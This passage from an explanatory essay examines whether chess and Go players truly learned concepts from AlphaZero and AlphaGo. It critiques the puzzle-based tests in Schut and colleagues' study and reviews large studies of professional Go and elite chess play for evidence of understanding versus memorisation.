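The puzzle score is better evidence of understanding than a simple count of matching moves, because a move was marked wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. This excludes lucky guesses, at least when players explained themselves fully. But the reasoning concerned one position at a time, and players did not have to say which puzzles shared a concept or what those puzzles had in common. Schut and colleagues admit that the link between two of their examples is not immediately clear. A correct answer is therefore evidence that a player understood the plan in that position, but not that they grasped the concept behind several such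 plans.

The players' comments are favourable but have a similar limit. They described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural". One explained in detail why a quiet queen move was useful, including how it prepared a pawn advance that players normally avoid because it exposes their own king. AlphaZero had supplied the line, so the comment shows that the player could follow the plan rather than find one like it.

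Some players had trouble applying what they had seen. Schut and colleagues describe a player who seemed not to learn a concept, answering correctly before the lesson and incorrectly afterwards. They say overthinking may have affected the scores. Someone who has just seen a series of surprising solutions may over-apply the lesson and look for a surprise where a simpler move is best.

Another comment in the preprint is that AlphaZero's move is wrong in practice. AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people play opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes. A grandmaster may understand AlphaZero's plan but choose a move that is harder for a human opponent to answer. The grandmaster would then fail the puzzle despite understanding the plan.

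Even a reliable rise in the score would not show that the players had a better mental model of AlphaZero. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so it resembles forward simulation. But those moves are usually very strong, so anyone who gets better at chess will match more of them, just as anyone who recognises animals can predict the labels of an accurate animal classifier. To separate chess skill from understanding of AlphaZero, researchers could use positions where a stronger program has shown AlphaZero's move to be a mistake. Players who had only improved at chess would expect the right move, so predicting the mistake would require some understanding of AlphaZero itself.

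### Sorting positions or winning games

Kim and colleagues would use playing strength as the measure only if nobody could look up whether a position shows the concept. In this study, the direction v and AlphaZero's search determine which positions count as prototypes, so Schut and colleagues could have shown the players some prototypes and asked them to sort new positions by whether they showed the concept.

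Such a test would show whether players knew when a concept does not apply, which the puzzles did not test directly. But a player might recognise a concept and still be unable to find the right move. Players could also sort positions correctly using a superficial feature, such as an arrangement of pawns that most prototypes happened to share. And if v did not represent anything that influenced AlphaZero's choices, a perfect score would show only that the player had learned the researchers' definition.

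A rating measures something players care about, but it is too coarse to show the effect of a single lesson. Suppose a concept matters in one game out of 20, and knowing it raises the player's average result in those games by 0.1 points, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. That adds 0.005 points per game overall, or between three and four rating points against equal opponents. It would take many thousands of games to distinguish this gain from luck. A rating also wouldn't reflect a player's understanding of a plan that is too difficult to carry out during a game.

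The puzzles fall between these two tests. Players had to use the idea, and measuring this took only a few hours. But a player given a puzzle knows there is something to find, whereas in a real game they have to notice the opportunity themselves.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Much larger studies have examined the board game Go, in which players compete for territory by placing stones on a grid. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Superhuman programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began to train with them.

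*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games played between 2015 and 2019. Before the first AI-powered Go program came out, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 per cent. Players cannot consult programs during professional matches, so the improvement must have come from what they had learned beforehand.

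Choi and colleagues did not know who had used the programs, so they had no clean control group. Instead, they compared players under 27 with older ones, assuming that younger players used the programs more. The younger group improved by a further 0.2 to 0.27 points.

Players also chose the program's top move more often. Choi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the players had learned from the program, which seems right, but it does not show that they knew why the moves were good. Professionals can memorise openings, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that people copy programs' solutions and keep using them. In Choi and colleagues' data, younger players' use of the program's top move rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but their use of any of its top five moves rose by only 1.8 points more. Much of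 the extra agreement therefore came from players switching to the top move from another of the top five. Memorisation would produce this pattern, although better judgement could too.

How much players can see of a program's calculations may also affect what they learn. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. Their play improved very slightly in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see AlphaGo's moves but not use the program. It improved much more, mostly in the first 50 moves of a game, after open-source programs let them see the chances of winning and the planned replies for any position they chose. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning. But the new programs also gave players unlimited practice and immediate feedback on their own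 ideas, and either could have helped even if players learned nothing from the reasoning. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study saw AlphaZero's lines but could not check how it would respond to a different move. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study that comes closest to having a control group. Players in the Korean army who had no access to these programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement, although military service could have limited the players' training in other ways.

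Shin (2023) found that moves never seen before became more common after superhuman programs appeared, and more closely associated with good decisions, so players did not simply settle into a fixed set of new openings. Scientific American reported that the quality of human play in that study had barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victories. The original moves are some evidence that players had understood more than a list of answers, but players may still have copied a move from a program even if it was new to human games.

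Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions from the games of elite chess players between 1985 and 2021 and found that neural-network programs had not yet had a significant effect on the best players' decisions. Yet in 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said he had become "a very different player in terms of style" and credited AlphaZero's influence. He may have learned ideas from AlphaZero that were about as good as his old ones, in which case a measure of playing strength would not show what he had learned.

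The contrast with Go may also have simpler causes. Chess players had trained with superhuman programs since the 2000s, so neural networks gave them a smaller advantage. Earlier Go programs had been far weaker than professionals. Bilalić and colleagues also left out the first ten moves of each game because top players know them from theory, while Choi and colleagues measured only the opening, where players can most easily reproduce a program's moves from memory.
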